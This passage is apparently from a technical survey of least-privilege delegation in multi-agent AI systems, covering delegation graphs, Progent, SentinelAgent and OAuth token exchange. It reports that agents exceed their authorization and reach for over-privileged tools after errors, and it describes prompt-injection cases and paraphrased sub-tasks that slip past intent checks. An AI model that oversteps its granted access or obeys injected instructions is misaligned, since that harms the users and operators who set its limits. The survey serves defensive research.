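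The 23 permitted actions matter because a program that refused everything would have passed the other 76 cases. Muruaga designed both the system and the cases, which test narrowing together with the system's five other checks. Getting all 99 right is good evidence that the program handles the failures Muruaga thought of. It does not give an error rate for real delegations, because none of the cases came from actual use. Muruaga also presents no data from working deployments and has not had a computer check the proofs.

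### Delegation as a graph

*Overlaying Governance* represents delegation as a graph that a server consults at each request. Suppose Maria may view a folder that contains the third-quarter report. The system adds a link from Maria to the orchestrator when she delegates to it, and a link from the orchestrator to the research agent when the orchestrator delegates in turn. Each running agent also has a session, which the system places in an area of the organisation, such as finance. The research agent may open the report if a path of valid links leads to the agent from a person who may view the folder, and if the agent's session is active in the folder's area or in a larger area that includes it.

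Links can carry conditions, so this model adapts to circumstances better than fixed sets of permissions do. A conditional delegation might let an agent read an employee's mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company's network, or only for the next hour. A designer can combine such conditions with either full or scoped delegation. A delegation can also carry a hop limit *K*. If *K* = 0, the agent may not delegate further, and if *K* = 1, it may do so once. The core of the published model omits this limit, but a designer can add it by defining a separate relation for each permitted number of hops.

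The server looks up the person's own access each time, so a change takes effect at the next check. If Maria loses the right to view the folder and no other link connects the agents to someone who has it, all the agents lose it too, and nobody has to find and replace their tokens. The extra lookups slow the checks moderately. In the largest test, with about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower.

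The main theorem in *Overlaying Governance* guarantees that whenever an agent gains access, some person has that access, a valid path leads from the person to the agent, and the agent's session is in a suitable area. It does not compare the agent's access with its parent's. Suppose Maria may view both the finance and payroll folders, and the orchestrator, whose session is in finance, delegates to a research agent whose session is in payroll. The research agent can then open payroll files that the orchestrator cannot, even though all three conditions hold. To prevent this, the system's designer would have to add a rule that keeps a child's area within its parent's. The paper leaves the ordering of scopes to that designer and the formal treatment of attenuation to later work.

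The published schema also uses the same delegation links for viewing and editing. If Maria can edit a folder, an agent she meant to give only read access could qualify as an editor, unless a condition on the link or a different choice of area prevents it. The paper's own example includes a document reader with a read-only delegation, which would need such a condition or choice of area to be read-only in practice.

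### Levels of access for skills

A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent new instructions, code or tools. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes what a skill may do with four levels of access:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN.

The sign ⊑ means that the level on the right includes the one on the left, and ADMIN adds the power to grant or revoke other principals' access. A skill has one level for each of eight types of resource, including the filesystem, the network, the command shell and databases. When one skill delegates to another, the child's level for each type must not exceed its parent's. Scopes ordered this way form a lattice, which means that any two have a largest common part and a smallest scope that contains both.

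Because the levels are ordered, a program can check a delegation by comparing eight pairs of levels and can report exactly which ones are too high. The levels also allow a check before anything runs. Bhardwaj's software infers the permissions a skill needs from its text. A web address implies at least READ on the network, and a shell command implies WRITE on the shell. The software then compares these inferred levels with what the skill's author declared.

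The drawback is that permissions are coarse. Read access to the filesystem covers every file, so Maria's agents would all have the same filesystem level, and none could be given the third-quarter report without the payroll. Since WRITE includes READ, an agent that can add entries to a log can also read it. The eight types are also not fully independent. A child with WRITE on the shell but no filesystem access appears narrower than a parent with both, but it can still change files through shell commands unless a sandbox controls what they do.

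Bhardwaj has implemented only the check on the skill's text, and presents enforcement during execution as a design for future work. The guarantee covers only behaviour the analysis can recognise, so a skill that builds a web address while it runs may evade the check. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the software raised no false alarms, but its reported score implies that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones.

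The three models divide the possibilities between them:

| | Muruaga | *Overlaying Governance* | Bhardwaj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can separate one file from another | yes | yes | no |
| Compares each child with its parent | yes | no | yes |
| Follows changes in the person's own access | no, the scope is set at the start | yes | no |
| Can limit combinations of actions and total use | yes | not in the core model | no |
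| Estimates needs from code before it runs | no | no | yes |

### A chain that obeys the rule and protects nothing

Suppose Maria grants the orchestrator all her permissions, and every agent passes its whole scope to the next. The induction still works, and Muruaga's theorem holds if the role scopes are equally broad and the system handles budgets properly. But the reading agent can still mail the payroll to a stranger.

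Choosing a small enough scope is a separate task. Zhou and Zhang note that a system may rely on a model to select the scope, while the cryptography that protects an attenuated token only prevents later expansion. If the model mistakenly gives the reading agent access to every company file, the token will still allow that access. The proof also does not cover the first grant, because it takes *G* as its starting point. Tran-Truong and colleagues count the component that creates the first grant among the parts their system must trust, and state that the checker does not correct a policy that is too broad.

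Even sensible scopes limit the agents only partly. Together, the agents can make only the kinds of request that the first grant covers, but this does not limit how often they make them. Nor does it limit their authority, since an agent that can read the payroll may pass the text to one that can email outsiders. A single permitted request may also do more than it appears to. Zhang and Zhang distinguish the effects an agent requests from those that occur when a tool runs, and their proof has to assume that the actual effects never exceed the requested ones. They add that the proof does not show that an action serves the user's intent, or that information cannot flow between separately permitted effects.

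A single permission can be enough to leak data. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a checker ignores the content and quantity of data, it cannot prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see. For example, a code-review agent may have to read about an unpublished security flaw and then post a comment that outsiders can see. The agent needs the same permission to post a harmless comment as to post one that reveals the flaw.

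## Deciding how little a sub-agent needs

Before software can check a sub-agent's scope, a person or program has to write that scope by turning a request such as "summarise this report" into a list of tools, resources and limits. The subset rule does not determine which of the parent agent's permissions to include.

### From a request to a list of permissions

The reading agent is told to extract the important figures from the third-quarter report. "Extract" implies permission to read but not to write. "The third-quarter report" must be matched to a particular file, although the company may keep a draft, a final version and several appendices under similar names. Some tools also need limits on their arguments. The orchestrator, for instance, needs to email only one recipient. The reading agent's permission should end once it has returned the figures, because it no longer needs the file.

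Even someone who understands a task perfectly may find more than one minimal set of permissions for it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. It reports more than one minimal set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. The alternative sets always authorised different operations. For example, an agent that needs a report attached to an email might get it through the mailbox or through a shared folder where the sender also saved it. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. The safer choice depends on what else the mailbox and the folder contain, so the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

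### Four possible choosers

Maria knows why she wants the summary and which files would harm the company if they leaked. She also holds the permissions she would share. But she doesn't know how the orchestrator will divide the work or which tools it will call. Choosing every scope herself would use up much of the time she hoped to save by delegating. She may end up approving whatever the agent proposes.

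The operator can instead write a fixed role for each kind of sub-agent, like the role scopes in Muruaga's system. The operator's staff know the tools and the company's policies, and they write each role only once. If agents cannot edit the role definitions, no document that an agent reads later can change them. However, a role for reading agents has to serve every reading task, so it tends to cover every file those tasks might involve. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) observes that a policy permissive enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, while a policy designed for one task is too narrow for any other. Even a policy for one task may not be enough when several agents share it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) argues that, for coding agents, a single task-level policy cannot give two agents different authority.

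The orchestrator has the most detailed information about the sub-task because it wrote the instruction and has the intermediate results. It can also choose a scope in the same step with almost no extra work. But some of its information may come from an attacker. If a hidden instruction on the supplier's page is carried into the research agent's findings, the orchestrator could be misled into creating a sub-agent with permission to read both reports and mail the colleague, then telling it to send the full text instead of a summary. These permissions lie within the orchestrator's own scope, so the delegation passes the subset check. Even without an attack, an orchestrator may grant more than the sub-agent needs, because an unnecessary permission rarely causes a visible failure, while a missing one can stop the job.

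A separate policy service, often with its own language model, can take the request and the list of tools and return a scope. Designers can keep untrusted documents away from this service and make it apply the operator's rules to every delegation. The service adds delay and the cost of extra model calls, and it has only the information that other components send. If a misled orchestrator convincingly describes the wrong task, the service may return a scope that fits that task.

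### Policies written during the task

Progent is a policy service that can also enforce rules set by the operator. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and may set conditions on the arguments. The enforcement point blocks any call that no rule allows.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that it has to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model then proposes permissions to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the lookup returns the name, the model limits posting to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the attempt fails because no rule allows the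 agent to send email.

The legitimate to-do list and the hidden instruction both arrive in the results of tool calls, so they are hard to tell apart. Progent updates its policy in two stages. The policy model first decides, without seeing the result, whether a tool call might justify a change. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If it allows none, it takes effect at once. Otherwise, a person or a rule the user set in advance must approve it.

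In tests with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, another suite of injection attacks, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as before. The software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates are evidence that the generated policies are good, not that the approval step works. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

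The initial policy accounted for most of the reduction in the AgentDojo rate, bringing it to 2.5% without any updates. Human review of the initial policy and every expansion brought the rate to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would reject any change that added a malicious address.

In another test, on a coordinator with six specialised sub-agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But all seven agents shared one policy, so the test does not show how well Progent would choose a different scope for each. A developer can apply Progent to each sub-agent separately, but Progent derives the initial policy from the user's request, which it treats as trustworthy. That assumption is weaker for a sub-agent, because its request comes from an orchestrator that may already have read hostile text.

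PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), also derives permissions from the wording of a task. If a call falls outside those permissions, the user sees a dialog. This causes difficulty when a request refers to something indirectly, such as "pay the amount on the bill". The agent can avoid the dialog by looking up the amount and adding it to the task before submitting the task to the servers, but somebody still has to check that the bill is genuine.

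### How well models choose

The most direct evidence about orchestrators comes from ClawArena-Team, a test in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents and gives each one tools and access to files. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports results for two open models, including their precision, which falls when the orchestrator grants more than the sub-task needs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a precision of 59.9% for tools and 35.4% for files, and completed 45.0% of the tasks. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B had a precision of 48.1% for tools and 21.7% for files, and completed 38.8%. Both were much less precise with files than with tools. Precision does not count permissions that the orchestrator wrongly left out. These omissions may cause tasks to fail, but the completion rate doesn't separate them from other causes.

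Ordinary training examples don't teach this well, because a record of a successful task shows which files an agent opened, not which ones it needed. The researchers looked for that information in the instructions that come with skills. They had a model turn each skill into a task and a step-by-step procedure that listed the tools and files for every step. A second agent followed the procedure and delegated some of the steps, and a judge model discarded flawed runs, leaving 2,871 of 4,413. The researchers then removed the procedures, so that the model in training had to infer the right permissions from the task.

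This training raised the larger model's precision to 73.3% for tools and 59.5% for files, and its completion rate to 56.6%. Training on the same amount of data from two general collections, one about collaboration and one about tool use, raised the completion rate slightly, to 48.1% and 46.5%, but lowered file precision to 22.4% and 24.1%. Models can therefore get better at finishing tasks while choosing permissions less precisely.

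In AuthBench, where models set permission boundaries before work begins, leading models both withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). So the same scope can both break the task and expose unrelated files, and adding the missing permission would fix only the first problem.

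*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested which tools an agent uses when its scope already allows several. Each of the 544 scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

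Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and tested two simple remedies. One was an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry failed tools at the same privilege level. The other was a label on each tool giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table compares agents with neither remedy to agents with both.

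| Model | Powerful tool used too early, neither remedy | Both remedies | Completed without a powerful tool, neither remedy | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
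| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The first pair of columns looks better than the second because an agent can avoid using a powerful tool too early and still not finish the job safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks when it had neither remedy. Other models tried all three ordinary tools and then used a powerful one. Without the instruction, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they reduced early use by 19.3 percentage points but increased later use by 15.1.

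The rates also depend on the test conditions. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The general problem also affects newer and larger models. *FORTIS* (2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose skills and tools when they weren't shown privilege labels, and a later summary of the results describes substantial over-privilege.

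### Comparing a sub-task with the original request

A policy service can also check whether a sub-task still serves the purpose of the person who started the chain. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) includes this check in a service that must approve every delegation. The service issues a signed token that names the delegating and receiving agents and contains the scope, the purpose (in words and as a numerical vector), the applicable policies and an expiry time. The token also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the parent token, which links it to the rest of the chain.

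The service enforces seven properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The new scope lies within the parent's |
| P2 | The sub-task does not contradict the original request |
| P3 | Every policy attached to the original request still applies |
| P4 | An investigator can trace each action back to the person |
| P5 | The service limits what agents can do after it detects a violation |
| P6 | Agents make only the calls listed for their scope |
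| P7 | Agents return only the types of output listed for their scope |

Six of these are exact checks, but P2 depends on a language model's judgement of meaning. The service first searches the description of the sub-task for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate". A model then judges whether the description contradicts a statement that the agent performs only tasks that support the original goal. Finally, the service ignores any contradiction the model found if the description includes an ordinary work term, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious word. Patil added this last step because the model often mistook a legitimate change of topic for a contradiction.

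Patil tested the system on 150 attack scenarios and 366 legitimate ones. The complete system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate request, but P6 and P7 achieved the same result without P2. With a standard model, P2 alone caught 20 of the 150 attacks, and its practical benefit was stopping them before the agent received a token. When Patil disguised malicious sub-tasks with careful paraphrasing, 20 of 23 got past P2. Further training on 190 examples of government delegation raised P2's detection rate for malicious descriptions from 1.7% to 88.3%, but that rate was not measured on the paraphrased attacks.

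The perfect combined score calls for caution because Patil designed both the defence and the scenarios, and built each kind of attack so that P2, P6 or P7 could catch it. P7 also checks only the label giving an output's type, not the output's content. A reading agent allowed to return "report figures" can therefore return false figures under that label.

Similar wording cannot establish that an action serves the person's purpose. Patil wrote eight descriptions that each fit both a legitimate and a harmful task. "Review historical decision patterns for consistency" could mean quality control or working out how to manipulate an approval process. The standard model found no contradiction in any of the eight. A better model would face the same difficulty, because the words are identical in both cases and only the intended use of the results differs.

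The check also tests whether a sub-task contradicts the user's request, which is a weaker test than whether the sub-task needs the access. "Compare staff costs with the previous quarter" doesn't contradict Maria's request for a summary, but it might lead the sub-agent to the payroll files. The agent that asks for the delegation also writes the description, so a misled agent can describe a harmful sub-task in harmless terms and include the word "verify". An intent check can catch clumsy attacks and honest misunderstandings early, but passing it is poor evidence that a scope is necessary. Muruaga's optional map from actions to resources relies less on prose.

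Software cannot settle a question of purpose from wording alone, so someone has to answer for the choice of scope. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and co-authors, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It calls for clear roles and boundaries, a clear statement of intent and ways for the parties to establish trust. In Maria's case, a complete agreement would specify which file the research agent may read, what it must deliver and who answers for the result. The limit on access would still need outside enforcement, since an agent can accept responsibility for a task and then exceed its permissions.

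### Requests for more permission

Suppose again that the report refers to an appendix that none of the agents can open. The reading agent's request must go up the chain to a principal that holds the permission, in this case Maria. An agent lower down would break the subset rule by granting access it lacked. If a policy service granted access using its own broad permissions, an injected request could make it a confused deputy.

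An intermediate agent that holds the permission can answer the request itself. For example, the orchestrator could give the research agent the second-quarter report without interrupting Maria. But a misled orchestrator may approve an unwise request as easily as it may choose an unwise scope at the start.

Another approach is to decide in advance what an agent may request. PORTICO, the system in *Lingering Authority* (2026), uses a contract that lists the permissions available at the start and those available on demand. In one example, a coding agent changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to update a second file to match. The contract lists the second file as available on demand, so PORTICO grants access when the agent reaches that stage and withdraws it when the stage ends. If the agent asks for an unrelated notes file, PORTICO refuses, however plausible the reason. Whoever writes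 the contract must anticipate what the task may require, and an appendix that nobody expected would still need a new decision from Maria.

Systems cannot rely on agents to ask whenever they should. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in 6,864 runs, varying the software and the level of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of delegated tasks, more often because of ordinary pressures than malicious injections. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference, but asking the principal before finishing could help. *DelegationBench* (2026), which is unrelated to Patil's benchmark of the same name, found that models ask less often when they act than their own judgements of the same scenarios suggest they should. An enforcement point can partly compensate by refusing the call and passing a request to the person.

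That protection depends on whether the person reads the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may have been correct, and the figure does not show how carefully people read the prompts. But someone who finds nearly every request acceptable has little reason to study the next one, and an attacker's request may look much like the others. If tired users also grant broad, lasting permission, as Surapani and colleagues warn, one careless approval may cover many later actions.

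People should pay more attention to approval requests if they see fewer of them. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval, though this doesn't show how many requests a person would see in a working day. Users can reduce the number of requests further by approving some expansions in advance, such as those for tools that access only trusted local data.

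Requests from deep in a delegation chain are also harder to judge. Maria did not create the reading agent and may not know why it exists. To decide well, she needs to see the exact file, the requested action and the part of her task that requires it. An approval limited to that sub-agent and that job would be enough for the reading agent to read the appendix, while Claude Code's session-wide approvals grant broader access.

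## Narrowing through a central token issuer

After someone chooses a sub-agent's scope, the system has to record it in a form that the file store and the mail server will accept and that the sub-agent cannot alter. Companies that use OAuth already run a service that can do this, called the authorization server or issuer. When an application needs access to a user's account, the user logs in at the issuer and approves the request. The issuer then gives the application an access token to present to the service that holds the data, so the application never receives the user's password.

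Maria's orchestrator can get its own token this way. To give the research agent a narrower one, it has to make another request to the issuer.

### One exchange in Maria's task

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a request that a program sends to a token issuer to exchange one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it in January 2020 as RFC 8693.

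Suppose the orchestrator's token lets it read files, search the index and send mail for Maria. Before it starts the research agent, it sends the issuer its own token, which shows that the work is for Maria, and another that identifies the research agent. It requests a new token with the scope `files.read` for use at the file store. The orchestrator should also prove its own identity. An issuer may waive this proof, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for others.

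The issuer validates both tokens and consults its policy. It then either refuses or signs a new token with contents such as these:

```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the service that should accept the token, `sub` the person the work is for and `exp` the expiry time. The `act` field lists the actors, with the current one outermost and earlier ones nested inside it. If the research agent later obtains a token for the reading agent, the reading agent becomes the outermost actor and the other two move inward. Editing any of these fields invalidates the signature.

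If the orchestrator sends no token for the research agent, the new token it gets names only Maria, and the file store cannot distinguish the agent's requests from hers. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, calls for systems to replace impersonation with explicit delegation. One reason is that many logs currently record an agent's action as if the user had taken it.

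The orchestrator should make the exchange itself and give the sub-agent only the new token. In the standard's worked example, a service receives a user's token and exchanges it for a new one to use at a second service. If a sub-agent did the same, it would first hold the orchestrator's wider token, and an injected instruction could mislead it into using that token instead of exchanging it.

The issuer cannot force an orchestrator to exchange its token for a narrower one. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, so the orchestrator can skip the exchange and hand its own token to the research agent. Services can block this by accepting only tokens tied to a secret key that the holder must prove it has. This helps only if the research agent cannot use the orchestrator's key. South mentions such tokens as part of a security profile for high-risk financial services.

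### Why the list of actors narrows nothing

Jones and colleagues limit the `act` entries to identifying agents, so the entries can't include other information such as a separate expiry time or audience. The file store must base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the file store may not use distrust of the orchestrator as a reason to refuse the research agent. It also can't check the subset rule from this token, which contains the research agent's scope but not the orchestrator's.

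A related field, `may_act`, names a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If the orchestrator's token contained `"may_act": {"sub": "research-agent"}`, the issuer could use it to refuse a token for any other agent. This restricts who may receive permissions but doesn't limit which permissions they receive. The issuer also needs the sub-agent's identity when it creates the orchestrator's token, which is difficult if the model creates sub-agents as it works. The operator could register one identity for all research agents, but the logs would then be less precise.

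The issuer's policy determines whether scope narrows at each exchange. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they don't require the new scope to lie within the old one, so an issuer could return a token with a wider scope and still comply with their standard. An operator who wants attenuation has to configure the issuer to check every requested scope against the presented token's scope. For least privilege, the issuer also needs a rule about what access each sub-agent should have, such as Muruaga's role scopes.

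If the issuer grants a different scope from the one requested, it must report this in its reply to the requester. If the orchestrator's software checks the reply, the orchestrator can find out before the work starts that the research agent will lack a permission.

An orchestrator can unintentionally request more access than it needs. Under the standard, a request that names several services and several scopes covers every scope at every service. If an orchestrator asked for `read` and `send` at both the file store and the mail server, it would be asking to read Maria's mail as well as her files. Using a separate exchange for each service avoids this but requires another request to the issuer.

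### Naming one file instead of all files

The scope `files.read` may cover every file that Maria can read. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string whose meaning each service decides. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, consider such strings adequate for a request to read a user's profile but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. Their standard, RFC 9396, lets a program describe the permission in a structured object. For the research agent, the object might be:

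```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "https://company.example/files",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "reports/third-quarter"
  }
]
```

The issuer can put this object in the token so the file store can refuse a request for the payroll. An object of a different type could describe permission to send mail, with a field for the one allowed recipient.

Within an object, every listed action applies to every listed location and kind of data. A program that needs different actions on different resources can send several objects. In Muruaga's system, if one object covered both the reports and the drafts file, permission to write the drafts could also let the orchestrator overwrite the reports it reads. Using a separate object for each prevents this.

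The issuer can also fill in details that the program doesn't know. In one example from the standard, an application asks for account information without specifying any accounts. The user selects accounts on the approval screen, and the issuer adds them to the permission. Maria could choose between the draft and the final version of the report in the same way. This is practical when she first delegates to the orchestrator, but asking her again at every further delegation would soon tire her.

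The extra detail makes it harder for the issuer to tell whether a new request is narrower than an old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each service decides what its fields mean. For a simple type, the issuer can check that every requested action and location was in the earlier grant. But some services treat `write` as including `read`, so an issuer that looked only for identical words would refuse a narrower request for `read`.

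The operator therefore has to define each type of permission, write a rule for comparing requests of that type, decide how to show the permissions to users, and make the service enforce them. Ordinary scopes take less work, so it is tempting to keep using them for agents.

### Following a task across several hops

Each token exchange under RFC 8693 is a separate event. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that although the standard allows nested actors, it has no common rules for preserving and checking the delegation path across successive exchanges. They propose six formats, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose.

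A transaction token follows one request through a trust domain, which is a group of systems under a common security policy, such as those of Maria's company. The tokens are signed and short-lived, and one service issues all of them for the domain. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds fields for chains of agents. The tokens in its examples last five minutes.

Suppose Maria gives her task to an assistant run by another company. The assistant contacts her employer's systems, where an internal research agent takes over. The employer's token service issues a token that names Maria as the subject and the assistant as both the originating and the current agent, with a hop count of 1. Before the research agent calls the file store, it asks the service for a replacement token. The service keeps Maria, the transaction number, the audience and the originating agent unchanged, but makes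 the research agent the current agent and raises the hop count to 2. It may keep or narrow the scope but not widen it, and it must refuse a replacement if the hop count passes the employer's limit.

The token can also record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. If the company rates the assistant "low" and the research agent "high", the level stays "low" after the research agent takes over. The file store could then refuse payroll requests that began with the assistant, even when a trusted internal agent delivers them. RFC 8693 doesn't allow the file store to base such a decision on nested `act` entries.

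These fields are accurate only if agents request replacement tokens. Raut recommends this for every agent but requires it only where the company enforces rules based on the hop count or assurance level. An agent that forwards the token it received isn't recorded in the fields. If the service doesn't recognise a caller as an agent, it copies the agent fields unchanged, so unregistered temporary sub-agents could go uncounted. The `act` field may also cause confusion because it always names the first agent here, whereas in Token Exchange it names the current one. A file store that applied the Token Exchange meaning would attribute the research agent's actions to the outside assistant.

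*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field called `delegation_chain`, which holds a signed record of every delegation between agents. Each record identifies the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and can include the delegated policy and a short description of the work. When the research agent delegates to the reading agent, the issuer adds a record to the front of the list and keeps the earlier ones. Maria remains the subject, and `act` changes to the reading agent.

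The file store can verify each signature and check that the records form an unbroken chain. If the records include policies, it can also check that each policy is no broader than the one before, which nested `act` entries don't allow. The delegating agent can add its own signature, so that a compromised issuer cannot invent a delegation alone. But both the policy and the agent's signature are optional, and without them a token proves only that the issuer vouched for the sequence of agents.

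The draft is unclear about how far permissions must shrink. It requires the delegated scope to be a "strict subset" of the delegator's, yet allows the delegated policy to equal the delegator's. Its examples are also hard to reconcile with either rule. In one, the earlier record permits only `cart_op`, and the later record permits `inventory_check` for item 123. Read literally, the second agent may do something that the first could not. The issuer could approve this only with an extra rule that counts checking stock as a cart operation. A cryptographic signature would protect both records from tampering but would not reveal the mismatch.

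The three ways of recording a chain compare as follows:

| | Nested `act` in Token Exchange | Transaction tokens for agents | `delegation_chain` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed along the chain | usually the person | person, transaction number, audience, first agent | person, earlier records |
| Changes at each hop | current agent | current agent, hop count, list of requesting services | current agent, one new record |
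| Rule against a wider scope | left to the issuer's policy | yes | yes |
| Limit on hops | none in the standard | set by the company | five recommended |
| IETF status | proposed standard | individual draft, second revision, May 2026 | individual draft, first version, March 2026 |

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months unless its author replaces it. The March version of the `delegation_chain` proposal was set to expire on 18 September 2026, and the May version of Raut's draft on 23 November. The IETF's OAuth working group has its own draft for basic transaction tokens, but the agent fields are Raut's proposal. Raut's April version put the agent and the person in new fields called `actor` and `principal`, and the May version replaced these with `act` and `sub`. A company that builds on either proposal will probably need to revise its software.

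### Delegation to another organisation

Suppose the research agent needs an invoice from a supplier's file store. The supplier won't automatically accept a token issued by Maria's employer, and it may never have heard of the research agent. Jones and colleagues mention that a program can use a signed token from one issuer to request an access token from another. The orchestrator would ask its own company's issuer for a signed token addressed to the supplier's issuer, then exchange it there for a token for the supplier's file store. The OAuth working group has been developing a draft on this approach, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, which Liu and colleagues cite as work in progress.

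Maria's employer sets the policy on whether the agent may ask for outside access and what the signed statement contains, while the supplier sets the policy on whether to trust that statement and which of its files the resulting token opens. The supplier's issuer makes the last decision, so permissions are sure to shrink across the boundary only if that issuer treats the employer's statement as an upper limit.

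That is hard to do when the two sides name permissions differently. The employer might use `files.read` for the current version of a document, while the supplier uses `documents.view` for the document, its comments and all its old versions. Identical names can be worse, because a program may accept the other side's `read` without anyone noticing that it covers more. RFC 9396 requires an issuer to reject any type of permission it doesn't know, so an unfamiliar name stops the request. To prevent accidental matches, it recommends that designers of services used across different issuers base the names of their permission types on web addresses they control.

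Somebody still has to decide which of the supplier's permissions corresponds to "read this invoice". If that person chooses a role that can read all correspondence between the two companies, the research agent gains access that Maria never granted, even if both issuers follow their own rules. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that programs look up descriptions of permission types automatically instead of relying on private agreements. This would help the orchestrator write a request in the supplier's format, but the companies would still have to agree on which permissions are equivalent.

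They also need a common way to describe the agents. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications do not represent delegated actors consistently across token types. South judged in October 2025 that OAuth works well for agents inside one trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross domains or run for long periods without the user.

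### When a central issuer is worth the cost

Central control is most useful when an operator changes what its agents may do. If Maria's employer decides that research agents may no longer open personnel files, it can change one policy, which will then apply to every later token exchange. The issuer can also log each requested scope beside the scope it granted, which would reveal orchestrators that regularly request more than policy allows. These logs don't show how agents use their tokens afterwards, so investigators also need the logs of the file store and the mail server.

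South lists simpler revocation as one of the advantages. This depends on how the operator sets up the issuer, because under RFC 8693 an exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If Maria cancels the orchestrator's token, the research agent's token may keep working. The issuer has to either record which token came from which and notify the services, or make every token expire quickly. In one of the RFC's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

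Short token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuer. With one-minute tokens, a ten-minute reading job needs about ten of them, and an outage at the issuer would interrupt the job within a minute. One-hour tokens would let the job continue through a brief outage, but a thief could use a stolen one for up to an hour. The issuer is also an attractive target, since anyone who obtained its signing key could create a token with any scope the services recognise.

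South warns that central exchange adds delay but gives no measurement. The delay depends on how many exchanges must happen one after another. In Maria's task, the research agent might need one token for the file store and another for the index, which the orchestrator can request at the same time. The reading agent's token comes later, so the task waits for the issuer twice. Those waits are probably a small part of the total time, since several language models also write instructions and read a report. The delay would matter more in a system that creates hundreds of sub-agents for a few seconds each.

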